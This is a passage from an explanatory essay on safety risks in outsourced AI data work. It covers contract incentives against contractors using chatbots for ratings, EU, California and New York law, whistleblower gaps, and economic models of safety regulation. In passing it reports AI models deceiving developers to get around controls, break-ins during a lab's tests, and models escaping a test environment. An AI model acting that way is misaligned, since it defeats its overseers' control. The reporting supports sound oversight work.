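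**Held-back payment** raises L, but a modest amount deters only small-scale cheating. Say the developer orders 1,000 ratings for $40,000 and holds back $8,000, which the contractor forfeits if the developer catches a single chatbot rating. Using the chatbot for one rating saves the contractor $24 but costs it $240 on average. Using it for all 1,000 saves $24,000 and almost certainly forfeits the $8,000. Unless the contractor also loses future work, cheating becomes profitable at about 333 ratings. To deter cheating on the whole order, the developer would have to hold back more than $24,000, or 60% of the price, and a small honest firm might be unable to wait for that much of its payment. A right to reclaim earlier payments would have a similar effect, if the contractor still has the money.

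**Liability caps** lower L. If each bad rating does $300 of harm, the whole batch does $300,000, but a contract might limit the contractor's liability to the $40,000 price. A $40,000 loss is enough to deter wholesale cheating if detection is nearly certain. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and cheating is profitable. Removing the cap could drive away honest firms that fear ruin over a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep the cap for honest errors and remove it for deliberate or concealed deviations, although the developer then has to prove that a deviation was deliberate or concealed.

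**A duty to report faults** works only if reporting isn't too expensive. Suppose a contractor discovers after delivery that 100 ratings came from a chatbot. Replacing them costs $2,500, and the developer has a 5% chance of ever finding out. Staying silent is cheaper on average unless getting caught would cost more than $50,000. If the contractor would also forfeit the $8,000 by reporting the fault, that threshold rises to $210,000. The contract should therefore waive the penalty for faults that the contractor reports promptly.

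**Subcontracting terms** matter because the developer has no contract with a subcontractor's raters. The developer can require the contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors, such as a ban on chatbots, and to answer for their deviations as if they were its own. Even then, checking the subcontractor's ratings may cost the contractor more than it saves. If three in ten ratings come from chatbots and each check costs $30, the contractor would have to lose more than about $3,300 for each chatbot rating the developer caught to make checking every rating worthwhile.

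The developer can also reserve the right to approve subcontractors. In the earlier chain, the subcontractor's $6 margin made the expert lose $1 on every honest rating. If the developer refuses the extra tier, the expert earns $5 on each one instead and has future income to lose if caught cheating. The approval process would also show whether two supposedly independent contractors use the same subcontractor.

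### European law

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process used in the system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that the Act's rules on cooperation therefore apply to input suppliers as well as operators of high-risk systems.

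The article doesn't mention audits of suppliers, held-back payments or subcontractors, and it may cover only a company's direct suppliers. A software company that builds a recruitment tool on a developer's model needs an agreement with the developer, but the article does not clearly require one with the labelling firm that supplied the developer. The article also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, from this duty. The supplier of LiteLLM, the free library in the Mercor breach, would probably be exempt.

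None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, citing late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

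General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commits signatories to having independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum,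 so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that repeats a tester's false results might be able to rely on this exception, but its case would be weaker if it had never checked the tester's work, so it has some reason to check.

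Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers certain events that cause death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Irregular's tests, as Anthropic described them, probably did not qualify, and a batch of careless labels would be even less likely to.

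New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and put New York's Department of Financial Services in charge of rules and enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that developers will have to publish risk documents and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

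### Whether contractors' staff can speak out

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that this leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors, as well as many of the developer's own staff. A rater who learned that a labelling firm was delivering ratings generated by a chatbot would not be protected. The law also bars developers from using agreements to silence covered employees, but this doesn't help data workers who have signed non-disclosure agreements with a contractor.

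Other laws fill part of the gap. Luskin notes that California also allows claims over firings that violate public policy. New York's general whistleblower law has covered independent contractors since 2022. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to reports of violations of the Act. But careless labelling may breach a contract without violating the Act, and a rater in Nairobi may find it hard to use any of these laws. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would protect independent contractors who in good faith report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

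Without waiting for legislation, a developer could require each contractor to let its workers report shortcuts directly to the developer and not to punish those who do. This would raise p, since raters see things that an auditor may not.

### The dispute over legal distance

Critics of the data-work industry argue that outsourcing lets developers control the work without answering for it. Their best evidence is how detailed that control is. Varsha Bansal's 2025 investigation for The Guardian, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a December 2024 Google guideline that barred raters from skipping prompts outside their expertise, including medical ones. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One GlobalLogic worker, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Supervisors had told her to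 "just get the numbers done". On this view, Google set the terms that made errors likely, but GlobalLogic was the employer a worker could complain to.

Google told Bansal that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many data points it combines to help measure how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its models. The companies have a reasonable case, since whoever hires, pays and supervises a worker is usually best placed to answer for that worker's conditions, and a client can use a contract to hold a supplier to its promises. Outsourcing also suits work that grows and shrinks quickly. GlobalLogic began with 25 super raters in 2023 and reached almost 2,000, but by September 2025 layoffs had reduced its whole rating workforce to about 1,500. The article does not prove that Google outsourced the work to avoid liability.

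The argument about many data points is weaker. Averaging removes random errors, but a short time limit affects every rater. The ratings also weren't always independent, because raters who disagreed had to meet and agree on an answer. One rater said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing theirs. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that such group pressure could skew the results. Ratings that only measure quality can also affect a model indirectly, if Google uses them to decide what to fix or release.

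A developer has less legal responsibility for its contractors' working conditions than for its model's safety. It can respond to a complaint about wages by saying that the contractor is the employer. Under SB 53, however, the developer must publish a framework, follow it and report incidents, regardless of who labelled the data or ran the tests.

### How a rule for one company can reduce safety

A law that regulates only one company in a chain can change what the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. The developer brings safety to level x, and the second company then raises it to y. They share the revenue, which grows with y, in proportions agreed beforehand. Costs rise with the square of the safety that each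 company adds:

developer's profit = δ × r × y − c₀ × x²

second company's profit = (1 − δ) × r × y − c₁ × (y − x)²

Here δ is the developer's share, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. A regulator can impose a minimum on x, y or both, and a company that cannot make a profit under the rules drops out. The table is calculated from these formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ equal to 1 and the revenue split evenly.

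| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the second company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the second company | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the second company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

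The second row shows how a minimum can backfire. Without a rule, a developer that added nothing would earn only 0.125, because the second company would stop at a safety level of 0.25. With a minimum of 0.4, the second company has to reach that level by itself, and the developer earns 0.20 for doing nothing. That is slightly more than the 0.19 it earned by investing without the rule, so it stops investing and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the second company has this effect.

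In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies renegotiate the split after the rule is announced, and a minimum safety level of 0.49 reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum reduces safety.

The companies' combined profit is highest in the last row, and each earns more there than with no rule. They could not reach this outcome through an informal promise, because once the developer has invested 0.5, the second company would profit more by adding 0.25 than by keeping the promise. The rule makes the promise binding. A contract could do the same if the developer could measure the final safety level and enforce the agreement.

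Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a more reassuring result for a market with one model provider and several competing customers. The provider's safety training benefits all the customers, and each can add its own. If the customers want training worth 100 safety examples and the provider supplies the equivalent of 60, each adds 40. If the provider supplies 80, each adds 20, so the total stays the same. A required minimum has no effect if it is below the level the customers would choose. A higher minimum increases the total, although a very strict rule might drive the provider out of the market.

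Tsoy attributes the difference partly to how the earlier model treats costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of payment probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before the developer invests, so the developer can do less without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so a provider that has done less can't charge as much. A developer that withholds payment until it has tested a delivery gives its contractors a similar incentive not to cut back on the work.

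Neither model measures the effect of an actual law. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. In both models, the companies can see how much safety the others have supplied, whereas a contractor profits from shortcuts because the developer cannot see them.

The models also deal with customers who build on a finished AI model, not contractors who help to make it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer makes a comparison that fits contractors better. If restaurants have to inspect every ingredient but their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may relax their own checks. A labelling firm might likewise check less if it knows the law requires the developer to test the finished model.

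### Bringing the work in-house

A developer could avoid many of these problems by employing the raters, environment builders and testers itself. No outside firm would profit from delivering cheaper work at the same price. The developer could pay a flat wage, see the activity records and change unclear instructions without renegotiating a contract. By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, labelling dangerous requests could well be worth bringing in-house, because cost-cutting there can do a lot of damage.

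Uneven demand can make employing raters directly expensive. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 ratings in one month and 2,000 in each of the next two. Contractors charge $40 per rating, or $560,000 in total. Staff cost $25 per rating when fully occupied, but a team large enough for the first month costs $750,000 over the three months, or about $54 per rating. The developer could hire a smaller team and spread the work out, but that would delay training. The developer would also struggle to employ specialists in every subject from astrophysics to oncology.

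In-house staff can take the same shortcuts. An employee can use a chatbot to finish early, and a manager with a fixed budget and a deadline may approve labels without reading them. Boeing's missing bolts were a failure of its own procedures in its own factory. Anthropic found serious faults in its own training software, and OpenAI's models escaped from the company's own test environment. Bringing the work in-house may not improve whistleblower protection much either, since an in-house labeller is unlikely to count as responsible for managing critical safety incidents under SB 53.

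The strongest case for in-house work is in checking what contractors deliver, and the weakest is in safety testing, because a developer cannot independently assess its own model. A small permanent team could write the specifications, relabel random samples and try to cheat the graders, while contractors do the routine work, which varies in volume. The team would need the authority to reject a delivery even when that delays a training run.
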